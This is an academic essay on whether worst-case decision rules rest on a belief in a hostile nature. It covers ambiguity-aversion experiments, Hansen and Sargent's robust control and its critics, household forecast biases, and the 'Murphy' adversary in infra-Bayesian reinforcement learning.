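Yiu (2022) reports the results of the replication in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, a master's thesis at the University of Hong Kong. The replication had 804 American participants after exclusions, recruited online. They avoided ambiguity, and Yiu found support for three explanations: hostility bias ($h = 2.66$), anticipated regret ($d = 1.43$) and evaluation by others ($d = 1.41$). PCI RR had accepted the study's plan in June 2022, before there were any results.

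These are very large effects, and the one for hostility is so large that it is unlikely to describe people's choices. The statistic $h$ compares two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The effect size $h$ can't exceed $\pi$, or about 3.14, and a value of 2.66 requires two proportions at least 94 percentage points apart, such as 98.6% and 1.4%. If more than half of the people in the ordinary version already avoided the ambiguous bag, no change in the instructions could have raised that share by 94 points. The figure makes more sense if it reflects near-unanimous agreement about which way the bag was biased.

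Such agreement shows only that participants paid attention to the instructions. According to the plan, those in the hostility condition read that the mix of chips was unknown but "likely to be distributed in a biased manner against you". Yiu and Feldman then checked whether participants thought the bag was biased and how confident they were.

Before the study began, one of the reviewers, Hayley Jach, raised a related problem in PCI RR's *Stage 1 Review for Revisiting the psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*. Jach objected that the warning gives people information about the bag, so those who then avoid it may just be using that information sensibly. Yiu and Feldman replied that the warning doesn't reveal the actual odds. But it suggests that the chance of winning is less than one half, which is reason enough to prefer a bag with even odds.

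They also argued that the warning should make no difference to people who already think the bag is stacked against them. This is right, but it counts against the hostile nature hypothesis. **The more the warning changes people's choices, the less suspicious they can have been without it.**

The measure of social evaluation has a similar weakness. Yiu and Feldman planned to ask how justifiable a choice would be to others, on a scale from 0 to 6, but people may well think known odds are easier to defend without choosing them for that reason. Curley and colleagues had looked at whether each explanation affected what people chose, so evidence that people say they expect bias doesn't overturn that study's negative result on hostile nature.

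### Removing the reason for suspicion

Experimenters usually guard against suspicion by letting subjects pick the winning colour, so that whoever filled the urn can't know which colour to leave out. Many people still avoid the unknown urn, including half of Baillon and colleagues' control group.

Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker went further and concealed which prize the subject wanted. They offered 140 Dutch students one of two DVDs, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me if You Can*. Each student assigned X to one film and O to the other, drew a card from one of two stacks, and rolled a die to see which symbol on the card counted. Cards in the first stack had three Xs and three Os, while those in the second had an unknown mix. Most students who first wrote down their preferred film in front of the experimenter chose the known mix, while most who kept their preference to themselves chose the unknown mix.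 When the known mix cost 50 cents more, only 17% of the students with a secret preference bought it.

Trautmann and his co-authors concluded that secrecy worked by preventing embarrassment, since nobody can think you chose badly if they don't know that you lost. Among the students with a secret preference who had chosen the unknown mix, more claimed to have won the film they wanted than chance would predict, so some may have been saving face. The hostile nature hypothesis also seems to predict the effect of secrecy, because an opponent who doesn't know which film you want can't keep it from you. But the students who revealed their preference had little to fear either, because the experimenter would give away a DVD whatever happened, and the students assigned the symbols and rolled the die themselves.

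In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) worries that stressing secrecy may have made the experimenter seem more like an adversary. If it did, the students should have become warier of the unknown mix, but they became less wary.

Chen also reviews experiments in which nobody with a motive to cheat controlled the odds. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets had volunteers hammer nails into a sloping box without knowing what the box was for. Balls bounced off the nails into bags, and the numbers in the bags determined the contents of the urn. Most subjects still avoided the unknown urn, at about the same rate as when a person had set the odds. Chen objects that the experimenters told subjects they wanted the urn's contents to be unpredictable, which may have hinted that subjects should avoid it. The experiment is still good evidence that people can avoid unknown odds when they have nobody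 to suspect.

In Chen's own experiments, fellow participants determined the odds and had nothing to gain from them. In the first, 418 people in Zurich each sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to the others. They could bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. They said how much they valued each bet and received the one they valued most. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin. In the second experiment, subjects chose one bet directly. They could win €4 if their choice matched a ball from a virtual urn filled with the other participants' symbols. Again, more people bet on the symbols. According to Chen, Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker also found no ambiguity aversion when fellow subjects filled the urn.

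Chen thinks people avoid the usual urn because the experimenter knows more about it than they do. They can avoid it for this reason without believing the experimenter has stacked it, just as a buyer may avoid a used car because the seller knows its history, without believing the seller has damaged it. Chen's experiments removed the experimenter's advantage but may have given subjects one of their own. In the first version, people were much more likely to bet on the symbol they had sent, perhaps because they expected others to think like them. As Chen acknowledges, some subjects may have disliked the ambiguity a little but chosen the symbols anyway because they thought their odds were better than even.

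### A rival and an ally

Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, gave subjects a real opponent. An urn held 10 red balls and 20 black or yellow balls in an unknown mix. Subjects chose between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and one on "black or yellow". Each winning bet paid €4. Choosing red and then "black or yellow" means taking the known odds both times.

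| Who filled the urn | What that person received | Took the known odds both times |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow subject, as an ally | The same as the bettor won | 22.6% of 31 |
| A fellow subject, as a rival | €12 minus what the bettor won | 48.5% of 33 |
| The experimenter | Not mentioned | 57.5% of 40 |

People chose the known odds less often with an ally than with a rival ($p = 0.039$) or the experimenter ($p = 0.004$), and the last two did not differ significantly. Dominiak and Duersch concluded that subjects treat the ordinary Ellsberg experiment as a game against the experimenter. They cite a similar result from Anton Kühberger and Josef Perner, who in 2003 asked people to imagine playing with or against the person who filled an urn.

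These results could also arise because an ally makes betting on a single colour more attractive, since the two players can try to coordinate. If the ally adds 20 black balls and the bettor backs black both times, the bettor wins 4/3 bets on average, compared with exactly one under the known odds. So fewer people might take the known odds with an ally even if nobody is afraid of the experimenter. Dominiak and Duersch didn't include a third person with no stake in the result, which would have helped to separate fear of a rival from the appeal of an ally.

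A rival also can't hurt people who take the unknown odds both times. Betting on black and then on "red or yellow" wins once on average whatever the rival puts in the urn, because every ball that loses the first bet wins the second. A rival can hurt people who back one colour both times by guessing the colour and leaving it out, yet 45.5% of those facing a rival backed one colour both times. In the published version, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks*, Dominiak and Duersch (2019) conclude more cautiously that at least a quarter of subjects see the situation as interactive, while the others behave as theories of ambiguity predict.

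### A bet that no opponent can make worse

In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2022), Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus tested people with a bet in which an opponent could do them no harm. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and draws again, and the subject wins \$3 if the two balls match. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mix.

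If the chance of red is $q$, the chance of a match is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This is one half when the urn is evenly split and higher for any other mix. With 70 balls of one colour, it is 0.58. The worst an opponent could do is fill the unknown urn evenly, which would make it as good as the known one. Even so, 55% of the 708 people in a nationally representative American sample valued the bet on the known urn more highly.

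Some subjects may not have noticed that an uneven mix helps them, so Jabarian and Lazarus asked some people to choose between two ambiguous urns, one more uneven than the other. Those who correctly chose the more uneven urn still preferred the known urn as strongly as people who had not been given this hint. A separate group was used to test whether people believed an opponent could harm them by changing the contents between the two draws. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

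This result is hard to explain as fear of the worst case, and it doesn't fit the maximin rule. A maximin agent that considered every mix possible would be indifferent between the urns, and one that ruled out an even split would prefer the unknown urn. So for many people, disliking ambiguity involves more than giving weight to the lowest expected utility.

Unknown odds also make a bet more complicated, and some people may dislike that. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested people with different levels of sophistication on several sources of uncertainty. They found that a dislike of complexity explained part of the aversion to Ellsberg's urn, but only among less sophisticated subjects. At every level of sophistication, the main factor was how people treated unknown probabilities specifically.

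### When people prefer unknown odds

Experimenters have found that people often prefer unknown odds to known ones when they have a small chance of escaping a loss. Someone who thinks nature is always hostile should never prefer unknown odds that a hostile nature could make worse than the known ones. Suppose the known chance of escaping is 10% and the unknown chance is between 0 and 20%. Someone who hopes for the best might choose the unknown chance, but someone who expects an opponent to make it zero would choose the known 10%.

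People also like ambiguity in subjects they know well. Fox and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Chip Heath and Amos Tversky offered students bets on football games, elections and draws of poker chips. Students who knew about football but not politics preferred betting on a football team they gave a 70% chance of winning to a chip draw with the same chance. They preferred the chip draws to bets on the election. Students who knew about politics but not football had the opposite preferences.

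Ordinary suspicion can explain part of this pattern. A football fan has less reason to fear that whoever offers the bet knows more about the game. But losing that fear should only make the fan indifferent between the team and the chips, since the chance of winning is the same. Something else, such as the satisfaction of being right, must explain why the fan prefers the team. In Grieco and Hogarth's experiment on starting a business, people likewise sought out ambiguity when it concerned their own competence.

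Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people avoid ambiguity most when they can compare a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. When separate groups valued the two bets, the difference shrank or disappeared. They called this *comparative ignorance*. If the person who filled the unknown urn were hostile, taking away the known urn wouldn't make the bet any safer. Seeing both urns could be what makes people suspect hostility, because they wonder why anybody would offer the unknown one. If so, the suspicion depends on the comparison, and people don't bring a general belief in a hostile world to every bet.

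In another experiment that Fox and colleagues describe, Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin asked people to bet on which of two apples had more seeds. People would pay more for the bet before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone had counted the seeds. Counting the seeds doesn't change how many there are, so a belief that nature is hostile shouldn't make the two prices differ. A fear of better-informed people or a dislike of not knowing something that somebody else knows could explain the difference.

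Fox and colleagues think people dislike betting on their own ignorance, particularly about facts they could in principle have known. They tested this with an urn of three balls, each red or black. People who disliked ambiguity preferred betting on the colour of one ball, which depends partly on luck, to betting on which colour was in the majority.

Mild suspicion would also produce this preference. If someone thinks each ball independently has a 40% chance of being their colour, a bet on one ball wins 40% of the time, but a bet on the majority wins only about 35% of the time. Another of their results is harder to explain by suspicion. Describing the uncertainty as random or as something knowable could make a bet more or less attractive. For the hostile nature hypothesis to explain this, the description would have to change people's opinion of whoever set the odds.

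Klingebiel (2024), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, notes that researchers now expect people's attitudes to ambiguity to vary with its source, which makes them hard to predict. If a belief that nature is hostile explained these attitudes, it would have to vary in the same way. Someone might reasonably be suspicious of a stranger's urn and not of the weather, but it would be odd to think that nature is hostile when the bet is on an election and friendly when it is on football.

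### Why this doesn't settle what the minimum means

Suspicion is probably one reason among several that people avoid unknown odds, and it matters most when somebody identifiable can gain from the bettor's loss. This doesn't show that the minimum in Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula is partly a belief in hostility, because many of the people in these experiments don't follow the formula. They seek ambiguity in some settings, or avoid it when even the worst case is no worse than the alternative. We therefore can't infer from their reasons why an agent that always used the minimum would do so.

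*Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* reports two experiments, with 53 and 298 people, that compared the maximin formula with a model that represents beliefs and preferences separately. Participants learned about coloured lotteries by sampling from them, then chose between options with different amounts of ambiguity. The second model fitted their choices better, and people whose inferred beliefs were more spread out avoided ambiguity more. The researchers conclude that avoidance often comes from imprecise beliefs rather than an inherent dislike of uncertainty. Even if they are right, people with imprecise beliefs need not think the odds are set against them. Someone who has seen only a few draws may be unsure whether a lottery is good or bad, without thinking it is more likely to be bad.

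Dominiak and Duersch connect their experiment to the formula by saying that the minimum builds a malevolent nature into the agent's preferences, so the agent should behave the same way whether an ally or a rival fills the urn. They assume that the agent's prior set stays the same, because both groups of subjects know the same facts about the number of balls. But who filled the urn is also evidence about its contents, and a maximin agent can use that evidence to change its prior set.

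Suppose the agent expects an ally to favour black, and is sure that at least 15 of the 20 unknown balls are black. A bet on black then has at least a 15/30 chance of winning, compared with 10/30 for red. The agent bets on black, and then chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", so it is trying to coordinate with its ally. With a rival, it may think that any mix is possible. The lowest chance of drawing black is then zero, so it takes the known odds both times. In both cases the agent judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning, and only its view of what the urn might contain changes.

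Dominiak and Duersch anticipate this kind of reply and object that a theory can explain any choice if its parameters can change from one situation to the next. The objection is fair if the theorist picks the prior set after seeing what people do. An experimenter could answer it by asking subjects, before they bet, which mixtures they think an ally or a rival might have chosen. Any suspicion of the rival should show in those ranges before anyone takes a minimum.

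## What is the malevolent agent in robust control and macroeconomics?

An experimenter can ask people which mixtures of balls they think an urn might hold, but it is much harder to say which models of the economy a central bank should take seriously. The bank usually forecasts with one model. It suspects that model is slightly wrong, but can't list all the ways the model might be wrong.

The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a solution to this problem from engineering. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), they explain that control engineers in the 1970s found that policies designed for a model they assumed was correct sometimes performed much worse than they should have. The engineers then looked for policies that would work well under every model close to their own, a method called *robust control*.

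Most macroeconomists at the time assumed *rational expectations*, which means that the people in a model know the true probability of every event in it. Hansen and Sargent wanted to give those people the doubts that economists often had about their own models. Their decision-maker has one trusted model, and an imagined malevolent agent distorts that model to hurt the decision-maker.

### Making the opponent pay

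If the malevolent agent could distort the model without limit, it would make the worst outcome certain. Hansen and Sargent therefore charge it for each distortion. Let $q$ be the trusted model and $p$ the distorted one. The *relative entropy* of $p$ with respect to $q$ measures how far apart they are:

$$R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree. An option that yields utility $u(s)$ in state $s$ is worth

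$$V = \min_p\Big[\,E_p(u) + \theta\,R(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's penalty is added to the agent's payoff. The penalty is $\theta$ per unit of relative entropy, and a high $\theta$ keeps $p$ close to $q$.

To find the opponent's choice, let $Z = E_q[\exp(-u/\theta)]$ and define a distribution $p^*$ by

$$p^*(s) = \frac{q(s)\exp(-u(s)/\theta)}{Z}$$

Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $p$,

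$$E_p(u) + \theta R(p\,\|\,q) = -\theta\log Z + \theta R(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The last term is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so the opponent chooses $p^*$. This distribution is obtained by multiplying each original probability by $\exp(-u/\theta)$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. The option is worth $V = -\theta\log E_q[\exp(-u/\theta)]$.

Suppose a bet yields 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the trusted model gives each state a probability of 0.5. At $\theta = 1$, the good state gets a weight of $0.5e^{-1} \approx 0.184$ and the bad state keeps its weight of 0.5. Dividing both weights by their total, 0.684, gives the bad state a probability of about 0.73.

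| $\theta$ | Worst-case probability of the bad state | Expected utility under it | Penalty | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The definition of $V$ also guarantees that the bet's expected utility under any model $p$ is at least $V - \theta R(p\,\|\,q)$. If the bad state really has a probability of 0.6, the relative entropy is about 0.02, so at $\theta = 1$ the guaranteed expected utility is 0.36, and the actual expected utility is 0.4. An ordinary maximin guarantee holds only for models in the prior set, while this one weakens gradually as the true model moves away from the trusted model.

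Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, also consider an opponent who can choose any model whose relative entropy is at most $\eta$, without a penalty. This is the maximin rule, with the models within that limit as the prior set. With $\eta = 0.111$, the probability of the bad state can be anything from 0.27 to 0.73. The worst case is the same as at $\theta = 1$, but no penalty is added to the agent's expected payoff, so the agent values the bet at only 0.27. Hansen and colleagues prove that for each $\eta$ there is a $\theta$ that leads to the same decision.

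The value of $\theta$ that gives both agents the same worst-case model depends on the problem, however. Suppose the bet yields 2 in the good state instead of 1. The agent whose opponent faces a fixed limit on distortion still puts the bad state at 0.73, and its valuation doubles. The agent with $\theta = 1$ now puts the bad state at 0.88 and values the bet at 0.57, which is less than twice 0.38. Its opponent faces a penalty for each unit of distortion instead of a limit, so it distorts more when more is at stake. This agent's worst-case model therefore changes with the payoffs, as nature's choice in Wald's coin problem changed with the loss function.

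### The same policy without an opponent

The formula $-\theta\log E_q[\exp(-u/\theta)]$, which contains no minimum and no distorted model, was already familiar from *risk-sensitive control*. There, the agent trusts its model completely but dislikes risk more than usual. This agent also values the bet at $-\log[(1 + e^{-1})/2] \approx 0.38$ when $\theta = 1$. Hansen and colleagues credit Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) with first showing that a risk-sensitive policy also solves a game against a penalised opponent.

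Hansen and colleagues treat three descriptions as equivalent: the agent is more averse to risk, has expectations slanted in a "context-specific way", or faces a malevolent opponent. They value the equivalence partly because some versions are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret. The first two have no opponent. In the second, the agent's prior is the worst-case model, and the chosen policy is a best response to it. Some such prior exists for the choice from any single menu.

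The device reading does well here, since a policy can hardly depend on an opponent that we can delete without changing it. The belief reading is still possible, but the worst-case model is a poor candidate for what the agent believes, because it changes with the bet. A Bayesian who believed the trusted model, and whose utility was $-\exp(-u/\theta)$, would make the same choice as the robust agent from every menu of bets on the states. **If we have to attribute one fixed belief to the agent, it should be the trusted model.**

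The attitude reading also remains tenable, but anyone defending it has to say whether the agent dislikes risk or uncertainty about its model. In Evans and Honkapohja's *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (2005), Sargent says that fear that the model is wrong can look like strong risk aversion in some kinds of data, but is a response to a very different thought experiment.

Suppose the agent trusts the known contents of the first urn but doubts its best model of the second, which is an even split. At $\theta = 1$ it values a bet on the first urn at 0.5 and a bet on either colour from the second at 0.38, which is Ellsberg's pattern. A risk-sensitive agent values all of these bets at 0.38, because it minds the risk whether or not the odds are known. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart by offering bets whose odds both trust.

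### What the axioms add

In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms for a family of rules that includes both kinds of opponent. Under these *variational preferences*, the agent values an act at

$$V(f) = \min_p\big[E_p(f) + c(p)\big]$$

where $c(p)$ is the cost to nature of choosing $p$. If the cost is zero inside a prior set and infinite outside it, this is the maximin rule. If it is $\theta R(p\,\|\,q)$, these are Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences*. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, likewise treat problems with an entropy penalty as special cases of variational preferences.

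The axioms are Gilboa and Schmeidler's, except for a weaker version of certainty independence. If two acts are mixed with the same constant in the same proportions, replacing that constant with another still can't change how the agent ranks the mixtures, but changing the proportions can, so doubling the stakes need not double the value. The theorem derives the cost function from preferences, just as Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the prior set, so a low cost does not show that the agent thinks a model is likely. Maccheroni and his co-authors use the cost function to compare attitudes to ambiguity. If two agents have the same utility function, the one with lower costs is more averse to ambiguity.

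Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that Savage's *sure-thing principle* is the extra condition that picks out multiplier preferences. Under this principle, if two acts give the same results in some states, changing those shared results doesn't affect how the agent ranks the acts. Multiplier preferences satisfy it because each state adds a separate term to $E_q[\exp(-u/\theta)]$. Under the maximin rule, changing the shared results can change which prior is worst and so reverse the ranking. Strzalecki's theorem also lets an observer measure $\theta$ from choices, but only if the observer sees how the agent chooses when the odds are known. Without those choices, the observer can't distinguish doubt about the model from ordinary risk aversion.

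### Distortions that are hard to detect

Hansen and Sargent did not think their agent believed in the opponent. In 2001 they called the opponent "fictitious, a computational device for the maximizing agent to attain a robust decision rule." In the 2004 paper, the opponent's malevolence is the agent's "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". In later work they sound closer to treating the opponent as an expression of the agent's attitude to ambiguity. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, for example, they use preferences "to express aversions" to two kinds of ignorance.

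Hansen and colleagues also gave the opponent powers that suit the modeller. If an opponent with an entropy budget could start afresh at each date, it would reassign probabilities to events that had already happened or had become impossible, and the agent would no longer want to follow its original plan. They avoid this by letting the opponent carry forward only a specified amount of entropy. This keeps the agent's plan consistent, but it would be odd to believe that an enemy was limited in this way.

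The modeller still has to choose $\theta$. Hansen and Sargent do this by asking how easily a statistician could tell the trusted model from the worst case. The statistician sees a fixed number of observations and picks the model that makes them more likely. If each model is equally likely to have produced the data, the chance of picking the wrong one is the *detection error probability*. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different.

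For example, suppose the two states are the sides of a coin, the coin is fair under the trusted model, and the statistician sees 147 tosses. In the worst case at $\theta = 5$, the bad side comes up 55% of the time, and the statistician picks the wrong model about 27% of the time. At $\theta = 1$, the bad side comes up 73% of the time, and the error rate is well under 1%. An agent with this much data would therefore have good reason to worry about the first coin but very little to worry about the second.

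Hansen and Sargent apply the method to Laurence Ball's model of monetary policy, also with 147 observations. At $\theta = 25$, in that model's own units, the detection error probability is 0.25, so they think it reasonable for a central bank to guard against distortions of that size. The opponent adds persistence to shocks that are independent in Ball's model. The central bank protects itself by moving interest rates more aggressively. This policy does worse than the ordinary one if Ball's model is correct, but better if the shocks persist.

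The detection error probability ties the opponent's power to evidence, unlike the least favourable priors in Wald's coin problem. But it doesn't make the worst case more likely than the alternatives, since a coin that comes up bad 45% of the time is as hard to tell from a fair one as a coin that comes up bad 55%.

### Sims's objections

Christopher Sims thought economists were making too much of the method. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he accepts that worst-case reasoning may describe how some people behave, but sees no reason to recommend it to a central bank. An agent that applies the maximin rule separately to each decision can violate the sure-thing principle and accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

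The earlier maximin agent, for example, values tickets on red and on black from the second urn at 0.3 each. If it owns both and treats each sale as a separate problem, it will sell each for 0.35. Together the tickets were certain to pay 1, and it has sold them for 0.7. Sims thought most policymakers would change their behaviour if someone showed them consequences like this.

Strzalecki later showed that the charge about the sure-thing principle applies to the maximin rule but not to multiplier preferences. An agent with multiplier preferences departs from Savage's theory only in treating the odds it trusts differently from the odds it doubts. The old dispute about Ellsberg's urns is over whether that is a mistake.

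Sims did see a use for the worst case, as a shortcut for finding a prior. A policymaker could work out which beliefs would justify the robust policy and check whether they were close to their own. If the beliefs obviously made no sense, the policymaker should discard them. On this view the adversary is still a device, but one for suggesting a belief that the policymaker must accept before acting on it. Hansen and Sargent's agent doesn't need to accept the worst case, because it only wants to limit the damage if the trusted model is wrong.

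Sims also complained that the opponent altered relatively unimportant parts of the models. The studies he discussed varied the coefficients of equations that held only near the economy's normal state, and ignored larger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether falling prices could get out of the central bank's control. An economist might take a policy designed against this opponent to be robust even though the opponent could not change the assumptions most likely to fail. If Sims is right, the opponent in these studies isn't a good guide to what a sensible central bank should fear.

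In the interview with Evans and Honkapohja, Sargent said Sims believes that it is unwise to leave Savage's single-model framework, and that economists gain a lot by working hard to express their fears within it. Sargent replied that some of Sims's own early work had helped inspire the research on robustness. In the 1970s Sims had derived a formula for the error in an approximate model and used it to choose ways of filtering data. Sargent said this analysis had "a min-max flavor". This is a fair point about Sims, but it doesn't answer the objection about central banks.

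Hansen and Sargent's later paper *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* partly answers the complaint about large uncertainties. Its agent considers several explicit models, is unsure how to weigh them, and fears that each is slightly wrong. A modeller could include one model in which inflation affects long-run output and another in which it doesn't, but would still have to think of the right models to include.

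### Do households forecast the worst case?

None of this shows whether real people believe the worst case. Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2019) tried to find out from surveys in *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*. They start with Hansen and Sargent's formula but treat the distorted probabilities as households' actual beliefs. They "impose the hypothesis that agents answer survey questions" with the same probabilities that justify their actions. The paper began as a study of ambiguity, and its 2016 version was titled *Identifying ambiguity shocks in business cycle models using survey data*.

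Survey forecasts can provide evidence about people's beliefs that their choices alone can't. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models* explains that people who are merely averse to risk should still give unbiased forecasts, while people who believe the worst case should overestimate the chance of bad outcomes.

Bhandari and colleagues compared forecasts from the University of Michigan's survey of American consumers with those of a statistical model, using quarterly data from 1982 to 2015. On average, households' forecasts of inflation a year ahead were 1.25 percentage points too high, and their forecasts of unemployment were just over half a point too high. Both biases grew in recessions, and groups that overestimated inflation more also tended to overestimate unemployment more.

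Households seem to regard high inflation as a bad sign, so it can count as part of the worst case even though inflation often falls in a recession. In a similar survey by the Bank of England, between 50% and 80% of respondents said that faster price rises would weaken the economy.

In the formula, the forecast bias for any quantity depends on how it moves with households' future utility. If a quantity tends to be high when utility is low, worst-case beliefs make people expect too much of it. Bhandari and colleagues therefore built a model of the economy with shocks to productivity and interest rates, and let households' pessimism vary over time:

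| | Data | Model | Model without productivity shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation bias (points) | 1.25 | 0.90 | −0.32 |
| Average unemployment bias (points) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Volatility of unemployment (%) | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.87 |

The average level and volatility of pessimism were chosen to fit the biases in households' inflation and unemployment forecasts, so matching the size of those biases is not much of a test. Accounting for both with a single measure of pessimism is more impressive. When productivity falls, costs and prices rise while people lose their jobs, so households that fear low productivity expect both high inflation and high unemployment. Without productivity shocks, the worst case has high unemployment and low inflation, so the model gets the sign of the inflation bias wrong. Varying pessimism also helps to explain why unemployment moves so much. With rational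 forecasts, the volatility of unemployment in the model is only 0.55%.

The version of the paper published in 2025 uses a sample that runs to 2019. QuantEcon reports average biases of 1.22 points for inflation and 0.52 for unemployment, almost the same as before. It also notes that households in the model can become optimistic as well as pessimistic. When they are optimistic, the minimum in the formula becomes a maximum and the malevolent agent becomes benevolent. Fear that the model is wrong can't explain planning for the best case, so the formula now describes moods more than caution.

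These results count against one version of the device reading. If households trusted a correct model and used an imaginary opponent only to test their plans, they would presumably report the trusted model's unbiased forecasts in surveys. But households may instead trust a model that is too pessimistic. Bhandari and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the undistorted model is the true one.

People could also link inflation with unemployment for a reason unrelated to the worst case. Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Attention-Driven Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, find that a single component drives consumers' beliefs about the economy, and that consumers who expect an expansion also expect inflation to fall. They argue that because paying attention takes effort, people don't track supply and demand shocks separately. This could explain why the errors are correlated, but Bhandari and colleagues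 argue that theories of limited information usually can't easily explain why forecasts are so far off on average.

A better test would compare people who are hurt by different economic outcomes. A pensioner with savings in cash loses from inflation, while a borrower with a large fixed-rate mortgage may gain from it. If each believes their own worst case, the pensioner should overestimate inflation and the borrower should underestimate it. If both overestimate it, they probably share a mistaken view of the economy. In *Correlated Beliefs*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) have begun to collect this kind of data by asking a representative sample of Americans about their expectations in ten economic domains and questioning them again six months later.

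## What is Murphy in infra-Bayesianism?

The opponent in Hansen and Sargent's theory distorts a complete model that the agent mostly trusts. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel wanted a theory for agents that have no such model. Their subject is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in an unfamiliar environment. Theorists in this field usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. The real world is too complex for any hypothesis to do this, partly because it contains the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Murphy is whatever determines the rest, always in the way that is worst for the agent.

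### One Murphy for each hypothesis

An *environment* assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. A *policy* is a plan for what to do after every possible history. A hypothesis is a set of environments. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits, where one hypothesis might be that every other bit is zero. This hypothesis contains every environment in which that is true, even those in which no computer could calculate the remaining bits.

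The agent also has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. If it gives hypothesis $H_i$ the probability $\zeta_i$, and $U$ is the utility of the whole history, then a policy $\pi$ is worth

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{e \in H_i} E_{\pi,e}[U]$$

and the agent picks the policy that is worth most. Because the minimum is inside the sum, Murphy picks an environment within each hypothesis but has no say over which hypothesis is true.

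Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a machine put 50 red and 50 black balls in an urn, and gives the other 10% to the hypothesis that the urn could contain any mix. Murphy controls the mix only under the 10% hypothesis, where he chooses no red balls, so a bet that pays 1 on red is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.45$. This is the rule Ellsberg proposed, with 90% confidence in an even split. Kosoy points out that the agent could also merge its hypotheses into a single set, which contains every average of one distribution from each hypothesis, weighted by the agent's prior. The merged set puts the chance of red between 0.45 and 0.55, so the bet's minimum expected value is again 0.45.

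A hypothesis that gives Murphy complete control often has no effect on what the agent does. Appel's example is an agent that assigns 95% to the hypothesis that it is playing an ordinary gambling game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, every policy has the same worst case, so it doesn't favour any of them, and the agent plays the game as if it were certain that no meteor was coming.

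*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb 2025) presents the theory in its current form, with losses instead of utilities. Each hypothesis is a *law*, which assigns to each policy the credal set of probability distributions over histories that the policy could lead to. A policy's regret under a law is the amount by which its worst-case expected loss exceeds that of the best policy for that law. An agent learns a collection of laws if its regret under each of them becomes negligible as the agent grows more patient.

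Matolcsi (2023), in *A Very Non-Technical Explanation of the Basics of Infra-Bayesianism*, presents the same theory as a story about a "malevolent deity", Murphy, who controls the environment, wants the agent to lose as much as possible, and knows the agent's full policy from the start. Laws limit what Murphy can do, and the agent has to discover those laws.

In Matolcsi's example, the agent guesses the digits of a sequence one by one. The digit is 1 at positions not divisible by any square number above 1, and 0 elsewhere. None of the agent's hypotheses describes this pattern, but one is the law that every fourth digit is 0, which is true because 4 is a square. If the agent has learned this law, it will get at least about a quarter of the digits right. Matolcsi argues that if the agent did worse than this on the actual sequence, a Murphy bound only by that law would choose that sequence,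 and the agent would have a large regret under the law.

We can make the same argument without Murphy. The sequence obeys the law, and the agent gets about a quarter right on every sequence that obeys it, so it gets about a quarter right on this one. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent has found the pattern. If it always guessed 1, it would get every fourth digit wrong and still be right about 61% of the time.

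### What Kosoy and Appel say about Murphy

Appel and Kosoy define Murphy as "whatever force is picking the worst-case environment" in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020, signed Diffractor and Vanessa). They add that an agent with no adversary will do better than its guaranteed minimum, so their definition doesn't require an actual adversary.

Appel was blunter with a reader who worried that the agent would destroy useful resources to stop Murphy from using them. He replied that Murphy is a personification of the minimum in the formula and "isn't an actual foe", and urged the reader to work with the equations instead of thinking about Murphy in words.

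The equations don't entirely remove the worry, though. Appel considers an agent with two hypotheses. One is that the world is normal, and the other is that the more energy is available, the worse things can get. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while burning the spare energy is worth 0.3 under both. The agent will burn the energy if it gives the second hypothesis a probability above 0.7. It can do this without believing that anyone would use the energy against it, because the second hypothesis only has to leave that possible.

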